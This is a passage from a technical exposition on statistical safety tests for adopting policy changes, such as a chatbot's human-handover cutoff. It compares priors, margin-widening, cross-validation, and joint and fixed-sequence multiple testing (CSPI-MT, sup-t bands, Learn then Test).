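### What a wrong prior does

A prior that is too wide corrects the estimates too little, and a flat prior doesn't correct them at all. If the prior is too narrow, it shrinks the estimates so much that good cutoffs look weak. Suppose one of the 20 chatbots has a cutoff that truly improves the average outcome by 1 point, and its tuning estimate is exactly right. The prior with a standard deviation of 0.25 shrinks the estimate to 0.20 and puts the pass probability at 26%, when it is really 99%. A developer who tests only candidates with a good forecast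 would miss the best change available. Normal priors are especially likely to cause this error when most changes have little effect and a few have a large one.

The prior mean $\mu$ matters too. If most changes are harmful, a small positive estimate is more likely to be luck than a real gain. When the errors are independent, by Hu and Tang's formula, a change is worth adopting only if its estimate is above $-\mu\,\mathrm{SE}^2/s^2$. For the 20 chatbots, if the average cutoff lowered the outcome by 0.1 points, a cutoff's estimate would have to exceed 0.40 points for the best guess of its effect to be positive. An error of 0.1 points in $\mu$ therefore shifts the required estimate by 0.4 points.

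Hu and Tang tested a rule that took $\mu$ and $s$ from pilot runs and adopted a rewrite only if its measured gain and its shrunken gain were both positive. On sets of 16 questions, complete runs with this rule ended 2.1 percentage points below runs that adopted any measured improvement, though this overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The gap was 5.7 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, where the prior came from a single pilot run. The complete runs reused the same questions in every round, which the shrinkage formula does not cover, so they do not show that shrinking fails in a single decision. For isolated decisions on fresh questions, Hu and Tang found that calibrated thresholds helped, mainly by leading to fewer adoptions.

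### Widening the predicted margin

Designers of Seldonian algorithms usually correct for overconfidence without a prior. When they predict on the tuning data whether a candidate will pass, they multiply the margin by a factor $k$:

$$\hat\tau(c) - k\,z_{1-\gamma}\,\frac{s(c)}{\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}}} \ge 0.$$

UMass sets $k$ to two in its tutorial and calls this "a hack". The plain prediction can work well if the objective and the safety constraint favour the same solutions. If they conflict, the search tends to overestimate the chance that its candidate will pass, probably because it has overfitted the tuning data. RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for decisions such as approving loans, also doubles the margin, for bounds based on either Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t-distribution.

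For the chatbot, doubling the margin lowers the predicted bounds to 0.04 for near, −0.02 for middle and −0.23 for far. High Confidence Policy Improvement picks the highest estimate among the candidates predicted to pass, so it would now choose near instead of far.

These are also the ordinary lower bounds on the 400 tuning cases, because the tuning-set standard errors are twice those of the test set. With other splits, the two bounds differ. The code in *Safety Test* puts 40% of the data in the tuning set, a choice the tutorial describes as arbitrary, and twice the test-set margin is then about 1.6 times the tuning-set margin.

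Doubling the margin is equivalent to raising the required plug-in pass probability from 50% to 95%. The rule drops Middle because its pass probability is only 94%.

A fixed factor does not adjust for the number of candidates the developer compared. Each of the 20 useless cutoffs has a 5% chance of producing an estimate that clears the doubled margin, so at least one clears it on about 64% of tuning sets. Without doubling, at least one would clear the margin on about 99%. To reduce the 64% to 5%, the developer would need a factor of about 3.4. With plenty of tuning data and few candidates, however, a factor of two is too strict. Even if the developer knew for certain that middle improved the outcome by 0.50 points, the rule would reject it despite its 94% chance of passing.

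*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses a larger correction when training language models to avoid harmful answers. The correction is four times the margin for a single training batch plus twice the margin for the safety-test set. The paper explains that the margin is wider because training involves repeated comparisons, and reports that the factors of four and two balanced safety and helpfulness well in experiments.

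In 30 trials with a small model, every candidate passed the safety test. No trials used a narrower margin for comparison, so the results do not show how many candidates would have failed without the wider one, or how much it reduced helpfulness. Another experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF, which constrains the estimated average harm without any margin, in a single trial at each of five limits on harm. Both methods produced safe models at the three loosest limits, but only the method with the margin did so at the two strictest.

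### Limiting the distance from the baseline

Thomas and colleagues dealt with overfitting by restricting the search. Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability that the existing policy takes action $a$ in some situation, and $\pi(a)$ the probability under a new policy. They search only among mixtures:

$$\pi_\alpha(a) = \alpha\,\pi(a) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a).$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the existing policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. A small $\alpha$ limits overfitting, but it also rules out the best policies if they are far from the existing policy.

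They choose $\alpha$ by *k-fold cross-validation* within the tuning set:

1. Divide the tuning data into $k$ parts of about equal size. They use 20 parts, or half the number of records if that is smaller.
2. For each value of $\alpha$, find the best mixture on all parts but one and score it on the part left out. Repeat until each part has been left out once.
3. Choose the $\alpha$ with the highest average score.
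4. With that $\alpha$, search for the best mixture on the whole tuning set and send it to the safety test.

The score is the same quantity that their choice rule maximises, so it depends on the predicted bound.

On Mountain Car, the simulated control problem, Thomas and colleagues' method could improve the policy using 900 recorded attempts when it used the concentration inequality for its bounds, but needed only 400 with cross-validation. They do not show the results behind the figure of 400. When they repeated the procedure as new data arrived, they found that cross-validation helped most at the start. They switched it off after the first successful change because running it throughout took much longer and brought little further improvement.

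The saving may not apply to cutoffs. On Mountain Car, staying close to the existing policy makes the estimates far more precise because it keeps the weights of long action sequences from becoming extreme. The chatbot's weights are already small. If the chatbot handed over each case above the new cutoff with probability $\alpha$, the improvement and its standard error would both be multiplied by $\alpha$. The signal-to-noise ratio would stay the same, so the developer would give up part of the gain without raising the probability of passing.

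A more useful limit for cutoffs is on the share of cases they reassign. The developer could compare limits of 10%, 40% and 90% by splitting the tuning set into 20 parts, choosing the best cutoff within each limit on 19 of them, and measuring its improvement on the twentieth. Selection doesn't bias this measurement because the cases are different from those used to choose the cutoff. For the 20 useless chatbot cutoffs, the cross-validated improvement of the winner would average zero over many tuning sets.

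Cross-validation can do much less on a single tuning set. If the same cutoff is chosen every time, the average of its 20 measured improvements equals its estimate on the whole tuning set. With a limit of 10%, near is the only candidate, so its cross-validated improvement is 0.30, the same as before. Each part also has only 20 cases, and near affects about two of them. A score that depends on a predicted bound, like the one in High Confidence Policy Improvement, would be very unstable with so few cases. The developer then picks the limit with the highest score, which again means choosing the best of several noisy numbers.

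### When a correction changes the choice

If all the cutoffs have equally noisy estimates and the developer has the same prior for each, averaging and shrinking leave their order unchanged. So does widening the margin, because the cutoff with the highest estimate also has the highest predicted bound. If only one of the company's 20 cutoffs truly helps, that cutoff has a 23% chance of ranking first, and none of these three corrections would raise it. To raise that chance, the developer would need more tuning data or priors that favour some cutoffs over others.

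The forecast still matters in such a case if a failed test carries a large penalty. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to losing 0.5 points per case. Testing the winner of the 20 useless cutoffs looks well worthwhile with a plug-in pass probability of 98% and an estimated gain of 0.93 points, but not with a pass probability of 25% and a shrunken gain of 0.19 points.

When some candidates have noisier estimates than others, as the chatbot's do, shrinking the estimates and widening the margin both usually favour the more precise candidates. Limiting the share of cases whose handling changes from the baseline has a similar effect, because cutoffs near the baseline have smaller standard errors. Averaging with a flat prior can favour either the more precise or the noisier candidates, depending on whether the developer ranks them by the product of gain and assurance or by the full expected gain.

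The corrections belong only in the choice of candidate. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes the same separation in clinical trials, where the prior serves mainly to plan the trial and statisticians may still analyse the data with a conventional test. UMass' *Coding Environment Setup* tutorial separates the two steps in code, with one function that computes a deliberately cautious bound for the search and another that computes the ordinary bound for the safety test.

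Doubling the margin in the safety test as well would reduce the chance of passing a useless cutoff from 5% to about 0.05%, which is much stricter than the tolerance requires. It would also reduce near's chance of passing from 98% to 69% if near's true improvement were 0.30 points.

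## Testing several cutoffs at once

If the developer sends only one cutoff to the safety test, the outcome depends on a choice made from 400 cases. CSPI's rule, which multiplies the pass probability by the estimated gain, chose the middle cutoff for the chatbot. Suppose a human helps only the top 10% of cases and makes no difference to the rest. All three cutoffs then have a true improvement of 0.30 points, but the estimate for the middle cutoff is twice as noisy as the estimate for the near one. The middle cutoff would pass the test 60% of the time, compared with 98% for the near cutoff.

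Cho and colleagues argue that choosing a single cutoff from so little data tends to be very unstable, whatever rule the developer uses. CSPI-MT therefore tests several cutoffs on the test set, and the developer can adopt any that passes. The test has to be stricter, because three candidates have three chances to pass by luck. In the situation just described, near would pass 96% of the time in a joint test with the other two. The developer's chance of a pass is 2 percentage points lower than with near alone, but at least 36 points higher than with middle alone.

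### How much stricter the test becomes

The simplest adjustment is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the error tolerance by the number of candidates. With three candidates and a tolerance of 0.05, each gets 0.0167, and the critical value (the number of standard errors the developer subtracts from the estimate) rises from 1.645 to 2.13. The correction is valid however the errors are related, because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual error probabilities.

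For cutoffs on a single score, that sum is too pessimistic, because nested cutoffs share noise and false passes tend to happen together. The *sup-t band* takes this overlap into account. Its name comes from the supremum, or largest value, of several t-statistics. To find the critical value, the developer takes these steps:

1. Estimate the correlation between the errors of every pair of candidates.
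2. Draw one random normal error for each candidate, with these correlations and a standard deviation of one, and record the largest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and find the value $z^*$ that the largest error stays below in a share $1-\gamma$ of the draws.

In symbols, if $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$ are the correlated errors,

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{j} Z_j \le z^*\Big) = 1-\gamma, \qquad L(c_j) = \hat\tau(c_j) - z^*\,\mathrm{SE}(c_j).$$

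Cho and colleagues use 10,000 draws, which for three candidates leaves a random error of about 0.02 in the critical value.

The chatbot's correlations of 0.50, 0.67 and 0.33 give a critical value of about 2.06, only slightly below Bonferroni's 2.13. The difference is larger for a long list of nested cutoffs, as the table shows for a tolerance of 0.05.

| Candidates | Bonferroni | Sup-t |
|---|---|---|
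| One | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| The chatbot's three | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Twenty with independent errors | 2.81 | 2.80 |
| Twenty evenly spaced on one score | 2.81 | about 2.4 |

*A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026), which builds such bands across thresholds, also notes that the saving is largest when estimates are highly correlated, as they are for neighbouring thresholds, and that the critical value rises slowly as thresholds are added. It credits Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2019) with showing that sup-t has the smallest critical value of any band that uses the same multiplier for every standard error. Bonferroni bands also use a common multiplier, so they are never narrower than sup-t bands, as *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (2025) also shows. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026), sup-t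 bands have exactly the intended coverage in large samples, while Bonferroni bands are wider than necessary.

With few candidates and modest correlations, the choice between sup-t and Bonferroni hardly matters. For an example with two estimates and two-sided intervals, *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (2025) gives a sup-t critical value of about 2.23, compared with 2.24 for Bonferroni. A developer who doesn't want to write a simulation loses little by using Bonferroni for three cutoffs, but would lose a good deal with twenty.

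The stricter critical value means the developer needs more test cases. To pass 90% of the time, a cutoff tested alone needs a true improvement of 2.93 standard errors. In a joint test with three candidates, it needs 3.34 with sup-t and 3.41 with Bonferroni. To make up for the increase, the developer would need about 30% more test cases with sup-t and about 36% more with Bonferroni.

### How CSPI-MT chooses the candidates

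Every added cutoff makes the test harder for all the others, so the developer should not send the whole list. Cho and colleagues build the set on the tuning data with a greedy procedure, which adds one cutoff at a time and never goes back on an addition:

1. Compute the plug-in pass probability of every cutoff. The cutoff with the highest one is the first candidate.
2. Keep only the cutoffs whose estimated improvement is at least as high as the first candidate's.
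3. Sort these by how strongly their errors correlate with the first candidate's, starting with the highest correlation.
4. Add the next cutoff on the list provisionally. Simulate the critical value for the enlarged set, and predict every bound in it from the tuning estimates and the size of the test set.
5. If all the predicted bounds are above zero, keep the new cutoff. Otherwise leave it out. Go on to the next one.

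The first candidate protects the pass rate, and the later ones offer a larger gain if they pass. A cutoff with a lower estimate than the first candidate's does neither, which is the reason for step 2. Step 3 starts with the cutoffs that share the most noise with the first candidate, because adding them raises the critical value least. But they are also poor safeguards, because two cutoffs with nearly the same errors will usually pass or fail together.

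An exhaustive search over 20 cutoffs would have to try more than a million sets, whereas the greedy procedure tries at most 19 additions.

For the chatbot, near has the highest pass probability, but its estimate of 0.30 is lower than those of middle (0.50) and far (0.55). The developer considers middle before far because middle is more highly correlated with near. With near and middle in the set, the critical value is 1.92 and the predicted bounds are 0.15 for near and 0.20 for middle. Adding far raises the critical value to 2.06, and the bounds become 0.14 for near, 0.17 for middle and 0.06 for far. All three bounds are positive, so the developer sends all three cutoffs to the safety test.

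The set of cutoffs to test shrinks when the evidence is weaker. If the tuning estimates stayed the same, including the middle cutoff along with the near one would require at least about 590 test cases, and adding the far one would require about 1,260. At a tolerance of 0.01 with the full 1,600 cases, the developer would test the near and middle cutoffs but not the far one.

The predicted bounds in step 5 include the first candidate's own. If that bound is already negative when the first candidate stands alone, no other cutoff can be added, and CSPI-MT sends only that candidate to the safety test. The drawback is that the procedure offers no backup candidate when the data are least promising.

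CSPI-MT also sends a single candidate to the safety test when all the estimates are equally noisy. The cutoff with the highest pass probability is then the one with the highest estimate, so no other cutoff qualifies in step 2. The company with 20 chatbots is in this situation. The method is meant for candidates whose estimates differ in precision, as they do for cutoffs at different distances from the baseline.

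Cho and colleagues describe step 5 in two ways. In their prose, the procedure adds cutoffs until a bound falls below zero, so it stops at the first failure. In their pseudocode, it skips the failing cutoff and continues down the list, as in the steps above. The two versions can give different sets. Suppose the developer also considers a cutoff that hands over the top 60% of cases and has an estimate of 0.32. It falls between middle and far in the sorted list, and its predicted bound is about −0.07. The developer would stop there under the prose version and never consider far, but would still include far under the pseudocode. Skipping seems the better reading, because one weak cutoff is no reason to exclude a stronger one further down.

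### The joint test and the final choice

On the test set, the developer re-estimates the improvements and their correlations, simulates a new critical value, and computes a lower bound on each candidate's improvement. Candidates with bounds above zero pass. Because the bounds are simultaneous, the chance that any cutoff worse than the baseline passes is at most about 5%. The developer can then choose any cutoff that passed.

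Among the cutoffs that pass, CSPI-MT picks the one with the highest estimate on all 2,000 cases. If the test set repeated the tuning estimates, all three would pass and the developer would adopt the far cutoff, even though the middle cutoff's lower bound is higher. The test would have shown that the far cutoff beats the baseline, but not that it beats the middle one, since an estimated difference of 0.05 points is well within the noise. The winning estimate is also too high on average, so the developer shouldn't report it as the expected gain.

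The preprint's formulas for the joint test contain two slips that need correcting before the test is programmed. Cho and colleagues define the critical value as the *lower* 5% point of the *smallest* simulated error, which is about −2.06 for the chatbot, and then subtract it. Subtracting a negative number adds the margin to the estimate, so the "lower bound" ends up above the estimate. For near, it would be 0.46 instead of 0.14. A cutoff with no effect would then pass about 98% of the time. Subtracting the absolute value fixes this. The formula for a single cutoff has the right sign.

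The preprint's other slip is to take the standard deviations from the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. They should be the square roots of the matrix's diagonal entries. Using the inverse would give a noisier candidate a narrower margin. When "far" is tested on its own, for example, its standard deviation would be 0.11 instead of 9.49.

A smaller flaw is that Cho and colleagues claim joint coverage, but their printed formula limits the error probability of each bound separately. The safety test requires all the bounds to hold together, which the sup-t construction does guarantee. These errors appear to be in the paper's text rather than its code. If the simulations had used the wrong sign, the joint test would have passed harmful cutoffs almost every time, and it did not.

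### What the chatbot's developer gains

The procedure admitted all three cutoffs because their tuning estimates were high, and the highest estimates tend to be too high. Suppose every true improvement is half its estimate.

| Candidate | True improvement | Passes if tested alone | Passes in the joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.15 | 60% | 44% |
| Middle | 0.25 | 47% | 32% |
| Far | 0.275 | 31% | 18% |

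The chance that at least one of the three cutoffs passes depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. It would be 44% if the errors were perfectly correlated and 69% if they were independent. With the correlations in the example, it is about 57%. That is higher than the 47% for middle, the only cutoff CSPI's rule would have sent, but slightly lower than the 60% for near. Given the true improvements, all three predicted bounds would have been negative, and the procedure would have tested only near.

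Besides passing more often, the joint test allows a larger gain, since a developer who tests only near can gain at most near's 0.15 points. The next table gives the average gain per case under three assumptions about the truth, counting a failed test as zero. The joint test figures are for a developer who adopts the lowest cutoff that passes, which is usually also the one with the highest estimate.

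| True improvements | Near alone | Middle alone | Far alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the estimates | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Half the estimates | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 for every cutoff | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The joint test comes first in two rows and is within 0.01 points of first place in the other. No single candidate does as well in all three. Middle is nearly as good in the first two rows but loses more than a third of the achievable gain in the last, where only the top 10% of cases benefit. In this example, then, the joint test mostly protects against a poor single choice, with little loss in performance, and adds little when the single choice was good.

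The correction only protects against luck on the test set. Candidates can still be admitted because of luck in the tuning set, so correcting the tuning estimates remains useful. For instance, if the developer shrank the estimates before step 1, weak candidates would be less likely to enter the set and make the test harder to pass for the rest.

### The experiments with CSPI and CSPI-MT

Cho and colleagues compared their two methods with two versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), one using a t-test and the other using Hoeffding's inequality. All four methods split the data in the same proportions as the chatbot's developer did.

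Three of the four settings were simulations, with a score $S$ spread evenly between −2 and 2. The fourth used data from a large randomised experiment in France on 33,797 unemployed people, some of whom got job counselling from a private provider and the others from a public one. The outcome was whether they had found work within six months, and the score was their age. The baseline sent everybody to the private provider. For each run, Cho and colleagues drew 25,000 people from the data with replacement. The gains in the table's last column follow from their formulas.

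| Setting | Average effect of acting | Baseline | Gain of the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | equal to $S$ | never act | 0.50 |
| Step | 4 if $S \ge 1.5$, −2 if $S \le -1.5$, otherwise 0 | always act | 0.25 |
| Harmful | −0.25 at every score | never act | none |
| French jobs | estimated from the data | private programme for all | estimated from the data |

The simulated outcomes were very noisy. Two further features, each with a standard deviation of 5, influenced the outcome. According to the printed formulas, one of them made the effect of acting vary between individuals with a standard deviation of 20, which is much larger than the average effects in the table. Cho and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.01 to 0.20 and ran each simulation 500 times per tolerance, so the standard error of a measured pass rate was at most about 2 percentage points.

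At a tolerance of 0.05, CSPI and CSPI-MT each passed the test more than twice as often as HCPI with the t-test in the linear and step settings, and about 50% more often on the French data. At the strictest tolerance, both achieved at least four times HCPI's average improvement.

HCPI with the concentration inequality never passed a cutoff in these three settings, although at least half of the candidates were better than the baseline, because its margin is so wide. For the French data, Cho and colleagues used 5.6 as the bound on the noise. With 20,000 test cases and a tolerance of 0.05, this gives a margin of 9.7 percentage points, so a cutoff could pass only if it raised the share of *all* participants who found work by more than that. In the simulations the bound was 66, and the best cutoff in the linear setting would need more than 100,000 test cases to pass with an estimate of 0.50.

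The safety test used the harmful setting, where choosing by estimated gain alone went wrong in more than 80% of runs. CSPI, CSPI-MT and both versions of HCPI went wrong less often than the tolerance allowed, at all 20 tolerances tested. The samples had 2,000 cases. The figure of 12,000 in one copy of the paper is almost certainly a conversion error, because the version made from the source files has 2,000 in the text as well.

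This suggests that the normal approximation works well at moderate sample sizes, but the setting is not the hardest possible, because a test errs most often when the candidates are only just worse than the baseline. With 1,600 test cases, the cutoff that acts on everybody is a little under half a standard error below zero, and it would pass a single test about 2% of the time at a tolerance of 0.05. We would therefore expect an error rate below the tolerance even if the approximation were slightly off.

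#### The estimator and the number of cutoffs

CSPI also more than doubled HCPI's pass rate in the two simulations, even though it sends only one cutoff to the test. So most of the advantage over HCPI can't come from testing several cutoffs. CSPI also differs from HCPI in its choice rule and in using a doubly robust estimate instead of an inverse-propensity estimate. Cho and colleagues did not run HCPI's rule with the doubly robust estimate, or their own rules with the inverse-propensity estimate, so the experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences.

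The simulation formulas give an idea of how much the estimator contributes. Among the cases a cutoff affects, the variance of the inverse-propensity contributions is about 1,400. A correct outcome model removes the part of the outcome it can predict, which reduces the variance to about 500 and has the same effect as having 2.8 times as many cases. For the best cutoff in the linear setting, tested alone on 1,600 cases, this would raise the pass probability from 19% to 35%, so the better estimator alone could account for nearly all of a doubling.

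The French results fit this explanation. Nobody knows the right outcome model for real people, and Cho and colleagues used a flexible machine-learning method, which improves more slowly with data than a correctly specified regression. They attribute the smaller advantage on the French data to this slower improvement.

Comparing CSPI-MT with CSPI shows the effect of testing several cutoffs. According to Cho and colleagues, CSPI-MT's increases over CSPI in pass rate and improvement were largest in the step setting. They note that in this setting the score is only loosely related to the treatment's effects, the treatment does nothing over a large range of scores, and the potential gains are smaller than in the linear setting.

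The large range without effects is probably the most important of these. Every cutoff between −1.5 and 1.5 has the same true gain of 0.25, because it spares the people whom the treatment harms and makes no difference to those in between. But a cutoff of 1.5 changes the treatment of seven times as many people as a cutoff of −1.5, so its estimate is 2.6 times as noisy. When tested alone on 1,600 cases, a cutoff of −1.5 would pass 35% of the time and a cutoff of 1.5 only 12%. The tuning estimates vary by chance within this range, so a rule that favors high estimates will often choose a cutoff well above −1.5. CSPI-MT starts from the cutoff most likely to pass, so it has a better chance of including one with a precise estimate.

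Cho and colleagues illustrate this with a run in which the one cutoff CSPI chose failed the safety test, while at least one of CSPI-MT's passed. A single run doesn't show how often this happens. They recommend CSPI as a light, reliable default and CSPI-MT for noisy problems in which many people hardly respond to the treatment.

### Sending several models to a final evaluation

Support for testing more than one candidate also comes from work on choosing between models. The usual advice in machine learning is to pick one model on validation data and evaluate only that model on the test data. Westphal and Brannath, two statisticians at the University of Bremen, have argued against this advice for medical diagnosis, where a false claim can lead to deaths and a regulator may demand proof.

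Westphal and Brannath, in *Evaluation of multiple prediction models*, accept that testing a single model makes the evaluation simple and unbiased. But they warn that if the validation data are few, the developer may choose an underperforming model and then evaluate it correctly. Even a large validation set can favour the wrong model if its patients differ from those in the final study, for example because researchers collected the data years earlier from hospitals with a different mix of ages. A random split prevents this mismatch for the chatbot, but a developer who tunes on last year's cases and tests on this year's has the same problem.

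The *maxT* test evaluates several models together, using the same critical value as a one-sided sup-t band. Models that make nearly the same predictions have highly correlated results, so the correction for testing several of them is mild. The developer has to choose the models before seeing the test data and cannot swap in another afterwards.

Comparing several medical tests on the same patients can be unethical if each test needs its own blood sample or scan. Westphal, Zapf and Brannath (2019), in *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints*, point out that this objection does not apply when all the models read the same image. The number of models to evaluate can then depend on statistical considerations alone. The same is true of cutoffs, because all the candidates use the same 1,600 past cases.

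The single-model approach does sometimes work. Westphal and colleagues cite a device that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its makers evaluated one model in a successful trial with 900 patients and got permission to sell the device in the United States. Westphal and colleagues consider this approach reasonable if the earlier data are plentiful and representative, a condition that scarce tuning data don't meet.

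In *Improving Model Selection by Employing the Test Data*, Westphal and Brannath (2019) trained four common types of model on artificial classification tasks and used the test data to choose among the shortlisted models. On average, this produced a better final model than the usual approach, and the evaluation succeeded more often. The later papers report the same two benefits from extensive simulations. These results are good evidence that the idea works beyond one research group's choice of cutoffs, although they concern prediction accuracy and most of the tasks were simulated.

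As a practical rule, Westphal and Brannath suggest evaluating every model whose validation result is within one standard error of the best. For the chatbot, the far cutoff has the highest tuning estimate, 0.55, with a standard error of 0.474. Any cutoff with an estimate above 0.08 would qualify, including all three candidates. The rule suits models whose estimates are similarly precise, but it excludes almost nothing when the cutoff with the highest estimate also has the largest standard error.

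The final choice can also differ. Westphal and Brannath select the model with the largest test statistic. For accuracy, this is also the model with the highest estimate, but for cutoffs it may not be. If the test set gave the same estimates as the chatbot's tuning data, the near cutoff would have the largest statistic, at 3.8 standard errors above zero, but the far cutoff would have the highest estimate.

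For the company with 20 chatbots, the one-standard-error rule sends several equally noisy cutoffs to the test, which CSPI-MT's greedy procedure cannot do. If no cutoff has any effect, the rule would send four or five on average. Suppose again that one cutoff improves the outcome by 0.5 points and the other 19 do nothing. The next table shows how often the helpful cutoff gets through if the developer always tests a fixed number of the best-looking cutoffs.

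| Cutoffs tested | Helpful one is among them | It passes if tested | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 64% | 15% |
| 5 | 61% | 37% | 23% |
| 10 | 83% | 28% | 24% |
| 20 | 100% | 21% | 21% |

Testing five cutoffs instead of one raises the success rate by half. Beyond five, the stricter critical value offsets almost all of the gain from adding more cutoffs, and the rate falls when all 20 are tested. The best number to test depends on how well the tuning data separate good cutoffs from poor ones. Westphal and colleagues propose a Bayesian calculation that uses the validation results to find the number of models with the highest expected final performance.

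## Testing cutoffs one after another in a fixed order

The joint test raises the critical value for every candidate, because any of them might pass by luck. *Fixed-sequence testing* keeps the ordinary critical value and restricts the order of the tests instead. The developer ranks the candidates before looking at the test set and then works down the list:

1. Test the first candidate at the full error tolerance, as if it were the only one.
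2. If it passes, test the next one, again at the full tolerance.
3. Stop at the first failure. The remaining candidates get no test, however good their estimates are.
4. Adopt any cutoff that passed.

For the chatbot's three candidates, the critical value is 1.645 at every step, compared with 2.06 in the joint test. Fixed-order testing comes from clinical trials, and *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) credits it to a 1991 paper by Peter Bauer.

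Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, give a short proof that no correction is needed. Let $c_{(k)}$ be the first cutoff in the order that is worse than the baseline. Any other harmful cutoff comes later in the list, and the developer reaches it only if $c_{(k)}$ has passed. Every possible error therefore includes a false pass by $c_{(k)}$, so

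$$\Pr(\text{any worse cutoff passes}) \;\le\; \Pr\big(c_{(k)} \text{ passes its own test}\big) \;\le\; \gamma.$$

The proof holds for any number of cutoffs and any correlations between them, but it requires the developer to fix the order without using the test data. If the developer ranked the cutoffs by their test results, the first harmful cutoff in the order would tend to be one that had done well on those cases by luck. The developer must also stop at the first cutoff that fails.

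Angelopoulos and colleagues state the first inequality as an equality, which is correct if every candidate before $c_{(k)}$ is certain to pass. In that case the procedure uses the whole tolerance, whereas the Bonferroni correction usually leaves much of it unused.

### How much depends on the order

The developer now has to use the tuning set to choose the order, and the three choice rules described earlier each give a different one. Ranking by pass probability gives near, middle, far; ranking by CSPI's product of pass probability and gain gives middle, far, near; and ranking by estimated gain gives far, middle, near. The table compares these orders with the joint test, assuming that the developer adopts the lowest cutoff that passes. The gains are averages per case, with a failed test counted as zero.

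| Procedure | Chance of a pass, true gains half the estimates | Gain, true gains half the estimates | Gain, true gains equal to the estimates | Gain, true gain 0.30 for every cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, middle, far | 60% | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Middle, far, near | 47% | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Far, middle, near | 31% | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Joint test of all three | 57% | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

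The chance that anything passes is the chance that the first candidate passes. If the true improvements are half the estimates, a developer who starts with near also gets through to middle in 36% of runs and to far in 20%. With far first, the rest of the list adds nothing, because the developer tests near and middle only if far has already passed.

Starting with near is at least as good as the joint test in every column, but the developer has only 400 cases to work out that near should come first. If the true improvements are again half the estimates, and the developer ranks the candidates by pass probability on a fresh tuning set, near comes first about 47% of the time, middle 29% and far 23%. The overall chance of a pass is then about 50%, lower than the 57% for a joint test that always includes all three.

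Overestimates therefore do a different kind of harm here than in the joint test. If the tuning set makes every candidate look better without changing their order, the fixed sequence is unaffected. But a weak candidate that looks strong enough to come first can end the whole test. Suppose luck on the tuning set put the useless cutoff from the earlier example, which affects only the top 1% of cases, ahead of near. It would fail 95% of the time, and in those cases the developer would never test near. In a joint test, the same cutoff would raise the critical value to 2.24 at most, and near would still pass about 94% of the time if its true improvement were 0.30.

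A fixed order also works badly for the company with 20 unrelated chatbots and only one helpful cutoff. If a useless cutoff comes before the helpful one, testing nearly always stops before reaching the helpful one. The helpful cutoff passes in about 15% of runs, which is no better than testing a single candidate, compared with 23% for the joint test of the five best-looking cutoffs.

When the cutoffs are on a single score, the developer may not need the tuning set to find a sensible order. If the cases with the highest scores are likely to benefit most from a human, the developer can test the near cutoff first, then the middle and far ones, moving away from the baseline. But the first step must not be too small. A cutoff that hands over only the top 1% of cases would pass about 33% of the time even if a human improved each of those cases by 3 points, because only about 16 of the 1,600 test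 cases would show the benefit.

A developer who is unsure of the order can start at several places in the list and divide the tolerance between them, as Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest. Starting at both near and far, with a tolerance of 0.025 each, gives a 55% chance of a pass when the true improvements are half the estimates. This is slightly worse than starting at near but much better than starting at far.

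Their more general method, *sequential graphical testing*, gives each candidate a share of the tolerance and sets in advance where that share goes if the candidate passes. For instance, if near passes at 0.025, the developer can add its share to far's and test far at the full 0.05. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case where the first candidate starts with the whole tolerance and each pass moves all of it to the next candidate.

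### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos and colleagues use these procedures to adjust machine-learning models after training. A trained model usually still has settings to choose, such as how confident it must be before it gives an answer. The user picks a measure of harm, called the *risk*, and a limit $\alpha$ that it should not exceed. The risk might be the share of given answers that are wrong. *Learn then Test* then finds settings that meet the limit:

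1. List the settings $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ to consider. For each one, state the hypothesis that its risk $R(\lambda_j)$ is above $\alpha$.
2. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis from data that the model has not seen in training.
3. Apply a procedure that limits the chance of approving any setting whose risk is above $\alpha$ to the error tolerance. The Bonferroni correction, fixed-sequence testing and sequential graphical testing all do this.
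4. Choose any approved setting, for example the one that answers the most questions.

A *p-value* is a number computed from the data that is rarely small when the hypothesis is true. Precisely, if the risk of setting $j$ really is above the limit, then

$$\Pr(p_j \le u) \le u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Approving a single setting only when its p-value is at most $\gamma$ therefore leads to a wrongful approval with probability at most $\gamma$. The safety test for a cutoff is equivalent, because the cutoff's lower bound reaches zero exactly when the p-value for "this cutoff is no better than the baseline" is at most $\gamma$.

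For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value

$$p_j = \exp\!\big(-2n\,(\alpha-\hat R_j)_+^2\big),$$

where $\hat R_j$ is the measured risk on $n$ cases and the subscript $+$ means that negative differences count as zero. Suppose a model gets 30 of 500 answers wrong, or 6%, and the limit is 10%. This p-value is 0.20, so the setting fails. The exact binomial calculation, which is available when every answer is simply right or wrong, gives about 0.001, and the setting passes easily. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers and a tighter relative of Hoeffding's inequality for other bounded losses. Both are valid at any sample size.

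### Below a limit or better than the baseline

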